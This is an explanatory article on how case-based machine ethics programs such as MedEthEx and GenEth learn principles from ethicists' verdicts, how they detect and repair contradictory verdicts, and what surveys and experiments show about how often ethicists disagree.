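# How machine ethics systems handle ethicists who disagree or contradict themselves

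## How a machine learns an ethical principle from judged cases

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines take ethical considerations into account when they choose what to do. Some programs use a moral theory supplied by the programmer, while others learn from cases. Each case pairs a described choice between two actions with an ethicist's verdict on which is ethically preferable. The program derives a general principle from its store of cases, called the case base, and can apply that principle to choices nobody has judged yet.

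The method is only as good as the verdicts it learns from. Ethicists sometimes disagree about the same choice, and sometimes contradict their own earlier verdicts. Any program that learns from verdicts needs a policy for these conflicts, even if its designers never wrote one down. It is easiest to see why conflicts cause trouble by following a program from its first verdict to its finished principle.

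Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built two programs of this kind. MedEthEx, which they developed in 2005 and 2006 with the computer scientist Chris Armen, gives advice on one type of medical dilemma. Its successor, GenEth, which the Andersons published in versions between 2013 and 2018, extends the method to any domain where an ethicist can supply cases.

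### Ross's duties

Before the Andersons built programs that learn, they wrote JEREMY, which carried out the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each action, it multiplied the pleasure or displeasure of every affected person by its likelihood, added up the results and picked the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) grant that this theory is consistent and easy to compute, but reject it because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists think is wrong. They thus let ethicists' judgments overrule a theory before any program learned from those judgments.

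Instead of a single rule, they adopted the theory of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) asked whether any one general character makes right acts right, and he ended up with a list of separate duties. He called them prima facie duties, meaning obligations that a person should try to satisfy but that a stronger duty can override. This notion is the most innovative element of his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). His list, which he regarded as open to change, has seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends for one's wrongs), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (bringing about the most good), nonmaleficence (causing the least harm) and self-improvement (developing one's abilities). Ross held that nonmaleficence is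 stronger than beneficence.

Ross gave no procedure for cases in which the duties conflict. He told his readers to use their intuition. The Andersons and Armen object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always claim that the duty on their side is the weightiest. They use their programs to try to extract the missing procedure from cases in which ethicists' intuitions are clear.

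### From a refused treatment to three whole numbers

MedEthEx deals with cases where a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended. The professional must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe this as a common dilemma "where the ethics is clear" in *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview with the two Andersons.

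Three duties apply: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. Respect for autonomy comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which adapts part of Ross's list to medicine. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the illness and the likely outcome without treatment, and is sufficiently free of both outside constraints, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

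The program needs a whole number for each duty under each action, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The numbers have fixed meanings. For nonmaleficence, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the professional could have prevented. For beneficence, −2 means that the other action would probably have greatly improved the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the patient's refusal scores +2 if the professional believes it to be fully autonomous and +1 if not. Autonomy never scores 0, because the dilemma always involves it, or −2, because nobody proposes to force treatment on the patient.

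In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an otherwise probably fatal infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicines. The doctor can try again to change his mind or accept his refusal. Trying again scores (+2, +2, −1) on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and accepting scores (−2, −2, +2). The verdict is that the doctor should accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. To turn this into a case, the program subtracts the rejected action's score on each duty from the preferred action's, which gives (−4, −4, 3). Each number is a duty difference, which measures how much more or less the preferred action satisfies that duty. Here nonmaleficence and beneficence count against accepting by the largest possible margin, but autonomy outweighs them both.

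MedEthEx learned from this case and three others. In one, a patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept his decision, since so little is at stake. Another patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The last has a large benign growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life, and he refuses simple, safe surgery because, the doctor believes, he is depressed. The doctor should try again to persuade both of these patients. Anderson and colleagues took the verdicts from a book on surrogate decision-making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own project's ethicist.

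| Reason for refusal | Preferred action | Duty differences (nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy) | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, antibiotic | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | (4, 4, −3) |
| False rumours, symptom relief | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | (0, 2, −2) |
| Denial of cancer, chemotherapy | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
| Depression, facial surgery | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | (0, −4, 2) |

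Each verdict also supplies the example in the right-hand column, so four verdicts yield eight examples. If accepting is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, and swapping the two actions reverses the sign of every difference. The program treats the original as a positive case, which must satisfy the principle, and the reversed version as a negative case, which must not.

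The table leaves out much of each case. The cancer and the rumours don't appear in the numbers, and the program treats two patients with quite different stories but the same duty differences as the same case.

### Rules made of minimum values

The learning technique is inductive logic programming, which builds logical rules from examples. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) explain in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that the learner starts with positive examples, negative examples and some background knowledge, and searches for rules that fit them all. They recommend the technique for ethics because it needs few examples, where statistical methods need many, and because it produces rules that people can read and correct.

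What MedEthEx and GenEth learn is when one action is ethically preferable to another. In both programs, the principle is a list of alternative clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for every duty difference:

*Action 1 is preferable to action 2 if (difference in duty 1 ≥ v₁ and difference in duty 2 ≥ v₂ and …), or if (difference in duty 1 ≥ w₁ and difference in duty 2 ≥ w₂ and …), or …*

A case must meet every minimum in at least one clause. Clauses set no maximums, so a clause that covers one case also covers every case that is at least as favourable to the preferred action on each duty. This is common sense, because improving an action in some respect without worsening it in any other should not turn it from the right choice into the wrong one.

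A simpler design would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted differences. Anderson and Anderson (2014) report in *GenEth* that they proved linear weights cannot capture the relations between duties, and the four training cases are enough to show this. The weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy (*n*, *b* and *a*) would have to give a positive total for each case.

- The rumour case, (0, −2, 2), requires *a* > *b*.
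- The surgery case, (0, 4, −2), requires 2*b* > *a*. Together with *a* > *b* this makes both weights positive.
- The cancer case, (2, 2, −2), requires *n* + *b* > *a*.
- The antibiotic case, (−4, −4, 3), requires *n* + *b* < ¾*a*.

No positive *a* satisfies the last two lines at once. Roughly speaking, a fully autonomous refusal counts for more than any weight can express, because the step from a partly to a fully autonomous decision moves the score by a single point and yet settles the matter. (Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum. The Andersons' own papers rule that out.)

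The search for clauses must produce a principle that is complete, meaning it covers every positive case, and consistent, meaning it covers no negative case. Meeting both requirements is difficult, though either is trivial to meet alone. A principle under which every action is preferable to every other is complete, and one under which no action is ever preferable is consistent.

### The learning loop

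The learner starts with a clause whose minimums are all set to the lowest value on the scale, so that it covers every case, positive and negative. It then raises the minimums step by step until the clause covers no negative cases. If this also excludes some positive cases, the learner adds a new clause, again with every minimum at the lowest value, and raises those minimums until the clause excludes every negative case while still covering at least one of the remaining positive cases. It keeps adding clauses until together they cover every positive case.

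Anderson and Anderson illustrate the loop with a car that can take control from its driver. The example starts with three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The car should leave the driver alone. The differences in the duties between leaving the driver alone and taking control are (0, 0, 2), and the mirror image is (0, 0, −2). The starting clause, (−2, −2, −2), covers both. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the mirror image, so the principle is for now a single condition on autonomy.

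In the next case, a driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take control here, which gives a positive case, (0, 2, −2), and its mirror image, the negative case (0, −2, 2). The existing principle excludes the new positive case and covers the new negative one, so the learner goes back to the most general clause and starts again with all four examples. It ends with two clauses. One requires at least −1 on staying in lane and at least −1 on autonomy, and the other requires at least 1 on staying in lane. Each positive case satisfies one of these clauses, and neither negative case satisfies either.

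Unlike MedEthEx, GenEth starts without a list of duties. The ethicist names the ethically relevant features of each new case, and the program infers from the verdict whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise each one. The case of a driver speeding towards a hospital adds two duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to persons, but doesn't change the principle, since the existing clauses already give the right answer. A case with a bale of hay on the road and another vehicle close behind requires a wider scale for harm and for collisions. After six cases, the driving principle has five clauses. The Andersons also produced principles for three other domains, and compared all four principles with the answers of five ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test.

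The learner stops raising a minimum as soon as the last negative case is excluded, so its clauses cover many cases beyond those that produced them. This makes the principle useful for new choices, but also makes it a guess. For instance, the one-condition driving principle requires only a difference of at least −1 on autonomy. Two actions that respect the driver's autonomy equally differ by 0, so each would count as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson therefore call the program's answers on untested cases provisional.

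### What MedEthEx learned

For the medical dilemma, the loop produced one clause per training case.

| Training case behind the clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any value | any value | at least 3 |
| Rumours | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Cancer | at least 1 | any value | at least −2 |
| Surgery | any value | at least 3 | at least −2 |

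Each minimum in the clause from the rumour case comes from an ethicist's verdict, because it is there to exclude a negative case. The minimum for nonmaleficence excludes (−2, −2, 2), the mirror image of the cancer case. The minimum for beneficence excludes (0, −4, 2), the mirror image of the surgery case, and the minimum for autonomy excludes the mirror image of the rumour case itself.

According to Anderson and colleagues, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence at all or violate beneficence severely. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. A slight harm is enough to justify challenging the refusal, but a lost benefit has to be large, which agrees with Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help.

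The dilemma allows eighteen possible cases: three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The antibiotic clause covers all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, the rumour clause decides two in favour of accepting the refusal, and the cancer and surgery clauses decide seven in favour of trying again. Four verdicts were enough to decide all eighteen cases, which is impressively few, though partly because the domain is so small. Anderson and colleagues note that other sets of clauses would also have fitted the training cases. Their set reflects a built-in preference for restricting as few duties as possible.

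### What the two demands take for granted

Completeness and consistency measure only whether the principle fits the verdicts, not whether the verdicts are right. Suppose the ethicist had mistakenly answered that the doctor in the surgery case should accept the refusal. The positive case would then be (0, −4, 2) and the negative one (0, 4, −2). The loop would drop the surgery clause, loosen the rumour clause to allow any value for beneficence, and still return a complete and consistent principle. Under that principle, a doctor challenges a refusal only to prevent harm, so the man with the facial growth would be left with his depression. The learner could not detect the mistake.

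Anderson and colleagues present their method as a form of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for moving back and forth between particular judgments and general principles until they agree. MedEthEx, however, moves only from judgments to principles. When a new positive case falls outside the principle's clauses, or a new negative case falls inside them, it keeps the verdict and changes the principle. GenEth does consult the ethicist again, but only when a new verdict contradicts a stored one.

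Meeting the demands also requires consistent verdicts. Raising minimums and adding clauses can separate the positive cases from the negative ones only if a separation is possible, and it may not be when the verdicts come from several people, or from one person over several months.

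## When two verdicts contradict each other

Two verdicts contradict each other if no principle can satisfy both, which depends on the kinds of principle the program can produce. MedEthEx and GenEth produce lists of clauses that set minimum duty differences. For these principles, an exact test for contradiction is to add two cases' duty differences together, duty by duty. If every total is zero or less, the cases contradict each other. If every pair of cases has at least one total above zero, and every case has at least one duty difference above zero, then some complete and consistent principle fits the whole case base.

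### Why the test works

The first of the proof's two steps shows that cases which fail the test cannot share a principle. Clauses set only minimums, so a clause that covers a case also covers every case with an equal or higher difference on every duty. Let *p* and *q* be two stored cases. The principle has to cover *p* but not −*q*, the mirror image of *q*. If *p* + *q* is zero or less on every duty, then −*q* is at least as high as *p* on every duty, so any clause that covers *p* also covers −*q*. Adding clauses doesn't help, because one of them still has to cover *p*.

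The second step shows that a fitting principle exists whenever the cases pass the test. Each stored case gets its own clause, with minimums equal to the case's duty differences. The clause covers only that case and cases at least as strong. Together, the clauses cover every positive case. They could cover a negative case only if some mirror image −*q* were at least as strong as some case *p*. Then *p* + *q* would be zero or less on every duty, which cannot happen if the cases pass the test. The resulting principle fits, but it is too narrow to be much use because it covers nothing weaker than the stored cases.

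If the preferred action does no better than the rejected one on any duty, the case fails when added to itself. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth checks for this and rejects a verdict as implausible unless the preferred action satisfies at least one duty better than the rejected action does, or violates it less.

The proof means that a program can look for contradictions by comparing each new case with itself and with each stored case, because three or more verdicts never clash as a group unless one fails alone or two clash as a pair. Weighted sums don't have this property. No set of weights fits all four of MedEthEx's training cases, yet they all pass the test for clauses. The antibiotic case, (−4, −4, 3), passes with two of the others by only one point, on autonomy. Adding the cancer case, (2, 2, −2), gives (−2, −2, 1), and adding the surgery case, (0, 4, −2), gives (−4, 0, 1).

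The test does not detect preferences that run in a circle. Someone who prefers action A to B, B to C and C to A might produce the duty differences (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and every pair of these passes the test. This makes no difference to MedEthEx, which never compares more than two actions. It matters more for GenEth, because Anderson and Anderson want machines to use its principles to rank many possible actions.

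### Two conflicts with the cancer case

In MedEthEx's cancer case, the verdict is that the doctor should try again to persuade the patient who denies his illness. The duty differences are 2 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy.

Suppose a second ethicist reads the same case and says that the doctor should accept the refusal. This gives (−2, −2, 2), and the two cases add up to (0, 0, 0). The new positive case is the mirror image of the old one, so the principle would have to both cover and exclude it.

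Suppose the second ethicist agrees about the cancer patient but also judges another patient. This patient has the infection that will probably kill him without an antibiotic, and he refuses the drug because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His refusal is not fully autonomous because he is misinformed, but the ethicist says the doctor should accept it. The duty differences are (−4, −4, 2), and adding those from the cancer case gives (−2, −2, 0). No total is above zero, so these verdicts also contradict each other.

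The verdict contradicts the other one even though the patients have different illnesses and different reasons for refusing. If a few extra months of life justify trying again to persuade a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous, then so do the many years that the antibiotic would save. The verdict also contradicts the one in the surgery case, since (−4, −4, 2) and (0, 4, −2) add up to (−4, 0, 0).

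The test can show which verdicts follow from the four training verdicts. The antibiotic case with the religious patient determines the verdict in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous, because no case has more at stake. The verdicts for refusals that are not fully autonomous are as follows, with the training cases in brackets and the other verdicts derived from them.

| Harm from accepting the refusal | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
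|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept (rumours) | Try again (surgery) |
| Some | Open | Try again (cancer) | Try again |
| Severe | Open | Try again | Try again |

The verdicts settle sixteen of the eighteen possible cases. In the other two, the patient would suffer harm but lose no benefit. MedEthEx's principle recommends trying again in both, but only because the clause it learned from the cancer case happens to set no minimum for beneficence. An ethicist who answered "accept" in the case of some harm would disagree with the principle without contradicting any verdict, and the learner could find a new principle that fits them all. In the sixteen settled cases, an opposing verdict contradicts a stored one, and no principle can fit both.

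### Contradictions between different cases

Anderson and Anderson describe contradictions more narrowly. GenEth looks for cases that have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts. This check would catch the reversed verdict on the cancer patient but miss the one on the misinformed antibiotic patient. A program that relied on it would store both verdicts and then search for a principle that doesn't exist. Each time it raised a minimum far enough to exclude the mirror image of the cancer case, it would also exclude the antibiotic case, and each new clause would have the same problem.

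Researchers in decision analysis made a similar correction to their method in the 1990s. The dominance-based rough set approach learns if-then rules from a person's choices between pairs of options, and one version stores each pair as a list of differences, much as the Andersons' programs do. In *Dominance-based Rough Set Approach, basic ideas and main trends*, Błaszczyński, Greco and colleagues (2022) report that an early form of the method compared only pairs with identical descriptions and could not account for every type of inconsistency. The developers solved this by checking whether one pair dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion. The test for clauses relies on the same comparison.

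The same comparison appears in law as a fortiori reasoning. If one party won a case, a party with an equally strong or stronger case should also win. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, illustrate a violation with two trade secret disputes. In both, the defendant could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and the plaintiff had taken measures to protect it. The first plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders but still won. The second plaintiff had disclosed nothing, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit, yet the plaintiff lost. If each factor scores +1 when it favours the winner and −1 when it favours the loser, the two rulings add up to zero on each of the two shared factors and −1 on both disclosure and deceit, so they fail the test.

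Contradictory rulings also affect later cases. Di Florio and colleagues imagine a third case, in which the defendant deceived the plaintiff but the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret. The plaintiff's case is stronger than in the first dispute, which the plaintiff won. The defendant's case is stronger than in the second, which the defendant won. The first ruling therefore decides the new case for the plaintiff, and the second decides it for the defendant. Researchers have built models that still make predictions from conflicting rulings like these, but such models can't treat every ruling as binding.

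### What can cause a contradiction

The test detects contradictions but can't explain them, because different causes can produce the same numbers. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, list three: the description of the cases leaves out an important distinction, the judges have different values, or the case is so borderline that even one judge might decide it either way. Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo, who developed the dominance-based approach, mention hesitation, unstable preferences, and imprecise or incomplete knowledge. Anderson and Anderson expect GenEth to reveal whether ethicists disagree about which features are relevant, to what degree they are present, or how much weight each carries. These lists overlap, and they barely account for simple mistakes.

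Missing or overly coarse features are the easiest cause of contradiction to fix. Morello and Ciabattoni found an example in a dataset of 264 American decisions on whether the police had enough suspicion to go on detaining a driver who might be carrying drugs. One factor in the data is that the contents of the vehicle suggest drugs. The government won some cases where this was the only factor on its side, but lost others where it had this factor and several more. According to the written opinions, this was because the factor stood for strong signs in the cases the government won, such as a powerful smell of marijuana or white powder visible on the driver, and for weak ones in the cases it lost, such as a faint smell or some syringes. Splitting the factor into two levels would probably remove the contradiction. Morello and Ciabattoni add that most of the inconsistencies in the data might come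 from courts in different jurisdictions categorising cases differently, in which case some of the judges may not have disagreed.

Ethicists can also agree on the features but disagree about their degree. Anderson and colleagues count the cancer patient's earlier death as some harm. Another ethicist might think the cancer causes the harm and refusing chemotherapy only forgoes a benefit. On that reading, accepting his refusal has the duty differences (0, −2, 2), the same as in the rumour case, where the verdict was also to accept. This ethicist could agree with all four training verdicts as the program stores them and still want the doctor to accept the cancer patient's refusal.

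The program's response would then depend on whose scores it used. If it recorded the second ethicist's verdict with the first ethicist's scores, it would find a contradiction, even though both ethicists weigh the duties the same way. If it used each ethicist's own scores, it would find no contradiction and would store the same patient twice with opposite verdicts. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that the ethicists agree about any particular patient.

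Ethicists can also disagree because they weigh duties differently. Two ethicists may give the cancer patient the same scores on every duty, yet one may think a doctor should leave him alone because respecting even a confused refusal matters more than a few months of life, while the other disagrees. More detail about the patient won't resolve this, since they already agree on the facts and how to describe them. Morello and Ciabattoni call this value pluralism. Of all the causes, this is most clearly a moral disagreement, although a dispute over whether some feature is relevant can be one too.

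In a borderline case, the reasons on each side are so evenly balanced that the judge can reasonably choose either. The form of the question is part of the problem. MedEthEx's trainer requires a correct action, so an ethicist who sees no reason to prefer either option still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. Błaszczyński and colleagues describe some versions of the dominance-based approach that avoid this by letting the person abstain from judging a pair.

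Finally, an ethicist may make a slip, such as misreading the description, overlooking that the rumours are false, or selecting the wrong action on the screen. Unlike the other causes, a slip gives no information about ethics, and the ethicist would withdraw the verdict on noticing the mistake.

The case base doesn't contain enough information to tell these causes apart. Reading the original descriptions can show that a feature is too coarse, as it did with the smell of marijuana. Having each ethicist score the duties separately can show whether they judge the degrees differently. Asking the same person again later, without a reminder of the first answer, can reveal slips and borderline cases. If the scores match and both ethicists stand by their verdicts, the cause is either a difference in weights or a relevant feature that nobody has named yet.

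### How GenEth repairs a contradiction

When a new verdict contradicts a stored one, GenEth prompts the user to revise the description of the cases by finding an ethically relevant difference between them. The user can add a feature that is present in only one case or widen the range of degrees for a feature they share. Anderson and Anderson's 2013 version also lets the user change one of the verdicts.

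They demonstrate the method with a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, and the right action is to notify. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify.

The second case fails the plausibility check on its own. The only feature the user has entered for it is benefit, and the preferred action does worse on benefit. Widening the range wouldn't change that, so GenEth prompts the user for a new feature. The user names respect for the patient's autonomy. The case becomes (0, −2, 2), listing harm, benefit and autonomy in that order.

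In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms disappear, and the right action is to notify. On the existing scale this is (0, 2, −2), which is the second case with the signs flipped. The user decides that the scale for benefit is too coarse and extends it from ±1 to ±2. The third case is now (0, 4, −2), and its sum with the second is (0, 2, 0), which passes.

The fourth case resembles the second, except that the patient doesn't respond at all. The right action is to notify, because the overseer needs to know about the silence. This case again gives (0, 2, −2) and contradicts the second. The user resolves the contradiction by adding a feature called interaction, which is absent when a patient stays silent. GenEth infers a duty to maximise interaction, and the fourth case becomes (0, 2, −2, 2).

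All of these repairs are convincing. Relief from debilitating symptoms matters more than a little extra comfort, and silence is different from refusal. Anderson and Anderson find contradictions so useful for discovering features that GenEth can ask the user for cases that contradict the stored ones.

### Are both verdicts correct?

Anderson and Anderson justify the repair by arguing that an action can't be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical. If the original verdicts are correct, they reason, the description must have missed some difference between the cases. The argument is sound, but a contradiction is itself a reason to doubt that both verdicts are correct. Their 2014 account of the repair discusses only adding features and widening ranges, although users can still edit stored cases. The verdicts are more likely to be correct if several ethicists agreed on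 each one beforehand, since they are unlikely all to make the same mistake.

If two ethicists give opposite verdicts on the same patient, the user cannot resolve the contradiction by adding a feature. The new feature applies to that patient in both cases, so whatever it adds to the duty differences in one case it subtracts in the other, and the total stays at zero. Someone has to change a verdict or a score.

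If the two verdicts are about different patients, the contradiction is too easy to remove. Any two patients differ in many ways, and the user only has to find a feature that favours the preferred action in one case and doesn't count equally against the preferred action in the other. The user can find one whether the verdicts are right or wrong, so finding one is no evidence that they are right.

Suppose the ethicist misjudged the case of the misinformed antibiotic patient by overlooking that the rumours were false. GenEth reports a contradiction with the cancer case and prompts the ethicist for a difference between the two cases. The ethicist notices in the descriptions that the antibiotic patient refused firmly, while the cancer patient hesitated. GenEth infers a duty to respect firm refusals, and the antibiotic case becomes (−4, −4, 2, 2). This removes the contradiction but keeps the mistaken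 verdict, which now rests on an invented moral distinction.

The new duty would also affect other patients. In the medication example, one clause of the final principle requires only a difference of at least 1 on interaction, with no minimum for harm, benefit or autonomy. The learner could treat firmness the same way, since no stored verdict would contradict such a clause. One wrong verdict would then have led to a general rule that doctors must accept every firm refusal, however misinformed the patient and however deadly the result.

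Adding firmness as a feature is just as misleading if the ethicist meant the verdict and gives more weight to any refusal, firm or not. The system would then record a disagreement about weights as a difference between two patients.

An ethicist can guard against both errors by testing the proposed feature on a new case. If firmness explains the verdict, the doctor should try again with a patient who has the same infection and false beliefs but refuses hesitantly. If the ethicist would accept that refusal too, they have not yet found the reason for the original verdict. If they now want the doctor to try again with both patients, the original verdict was a slip.

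## How often ethicists disagree with each other and with themselves

If contradictory verdicts were rare, designers could deal with each one by hand. There is no direct count of them for a case base like MedEthEx's. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of bioethicists, experiments on professional philosophers, and studies in which members of the public judge the same cases again days later.

### What bioethicists agree on

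For *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed American bioethicists who had presented at the annual conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities or had a post in a US bioethics program. Nearly half of those contacted replied, 824 in all. They agreed most strongly that a clinician may not give life-saving care to an adult who has refused it and is capable of making that decision, a question close to MedEthEx's dilemma. They were far more divided on assisted dying, with 59% considering it permissible for clinicians to help.

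Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compare these answers with those from their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals. Their respondents rated 60 statements on a five-point scale, and their answers ranged from near unanimity to an even split.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment | 95% | at most 5% |
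| Abortion is permissible | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Voluntary active euthanasia is permissible | 73.5% | at most 26.5% |
| Biomedical research on great apes is permissible | 33% | 52% |
| Children with gender dysphoria should have access to puberty blockers | 35% | 33.5% |

How much bioethicists agreed in Pierson and colleagues' survey depends on which questions one looks at. Schonfeld (2024), writing as president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, noted the high levels of agreement in the results. A summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, stressed that bioethicists' views vary on many issues.

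The consensus on refusals is encouraging for MedEthEx, but it covers only part of the program's dilemma. A bioethicist who thinks patients should be allowed to refuse can still want the doctor to try again to persuade them. Pierson and colleagues' question also doesn't mention anything like the false rumours, denial and depression in three of the four training cases, so a bioethicist could endorse the consensus and give either verdict on those three.

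The Andersons have claimed that biomedical ethicists agree more than other applied ethicists do. Neither survey tests this, because neither includes a group from another branch of applied ethics. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and 100 questions from across philosophy, but few of the questions concern the choices that doctors face. Räsänen and colleagues' results allow a rough check, since some of their statements had little to do with medicine. Their respondents were at least as united against the death penalty (85.5%) and for decriminalising marijuana (82%) as they were on abortion or euthanasia. Agreement seems to depend more on the particular question than on whether it is medical. The surveys support a narrower claim, that bioethicists agree about respecting a competent patient's refusal.

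Some of that agreement may also reflect who bioethicists are. In *#19 Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, an episode of their podcast, Pierson and Gibert say that 87% of their respondents described themselves as politically liberal. They also mention criticism that their sample leaned towards academics.

Hospital ethics consultants, who advise on individual patients, would be a closer match for the people who train these programs. *On What Grounds?* (2025), a pilot survey of consultants and ethics educators, covers the references they use but not the verdicts they would reach. A proper test would give many consultants the same cases and compare their recommendations.

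Religion predicts much of the disagreement among bioethicists. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, 60.5% of theists but only 10% of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible. For euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. Careless mistakes and passing moods would not correlate with religion this strongly, so a good part of the disagreement must come from lasting differences in moral view. Most questions lack this kind of evidence about why ethicists disagree.

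### Lasting differences and passing ones

A survey that asks each question once can't show whether two people hold different views or one of them would have answered differently the next day. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation in people's judgments into three parts.

- **Level noise:** some judges are harsher than others across the board.
- **Pattern noise:** judges differ in how they respond to particular types of case. One may be unusually strict with repeat offenders and unusually lenient with the young.
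- **Occasion noise:** the same judge decides the same case differently at different times, perhaps because of tiredness, mood or the case that came before.

The book calls all of this noise because it deals with judgments such as prison sentences and insurance premiums, which should be the same for people in the same situation, whoever decides. In ethics, a lasting difference in level or pattern may be a real moral disagreement. Only occasion noise is noise in the narrower sense of variation without a difference in moral view.

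Asking ethicists about the same cases repeatedly can separate the three. Suppose four ethicists judge the same four patients, all of whom have refused treatment, once a month for ten months, with no reminder of their earlier answers. The numbers in this table are invented and show how many times each ethicist said that the doctor should try again.

| Ethicist | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Total |
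|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Clara | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| David | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

Ben challenges refusals more readily than Anna, which is a difference in level. Clara challenges them as often as Anna does, but for different patients, which is a difference in pattern. David has the same total as Anna and Clara, but he shows occasion noise because he changes his answers on patients 2 and 3.

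In any one month, Anna disagrees with Ben about one patient in four, and with David about one in four on average. A program that collected a single round of verdicts would record the same rate of conflict for both pairs, although Anna and Ben will never agree about patient 3 and David may agree with Anna next month. If David's answers on the two patients vary independently, they will match Anna's exactly in a quarter of his rounds, Ben's in another quarter, and Clara's in another.

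The order of David's answers also matters, and the totals don't show it. If all five of his "try again" verdicts on patient 2 came in the first five months, he has probably changed his mind, and his later verdicts are the ones to keep.

### Order and wording

Experiments on philosophers give indirect evidence of occasion noise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether moral judgments depend on the order in which people read the cases. Their cases included two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. People who read Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch just as harshly, while those who read Switch first are more likely to accept Switch and still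 condemn Push. The order effects were about as large in philosophers as in two comparison groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant used a seven-point scale to rate the moral badness of Switch and of either Push or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second.

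The participants also chose between two programs for responding to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the description counted the people who would be saved, and 79% preferred it when the same outcomes were described by counting the people who would die.

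Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced these effects. Philosophers who knew the cases well, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion were no less susceptible. Making participants wait fifteen seconds and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case did not help either.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the order and the wording at random, so the groups should have held the same views on average. The gap of 47 percentage points between the two wordings therefore implies that roughly 47% of philosophers or more would have chosen differently had they read the other version. By the same reasoning, a different order would have changed the answers of at least 30% of ethics specialists, although that figure is based on only 99 people. The experiment can't show any one philosopher contradicting themselves, because nobody answered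 the same question twice.

One objection is that the philosophers were responding sensibly to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the safe program could save more than 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster each participant read about. Instead, answers about the second disaster shifted towards those that other participants had given to the opposite wording, as if people were trying to be consistent with their first choice.

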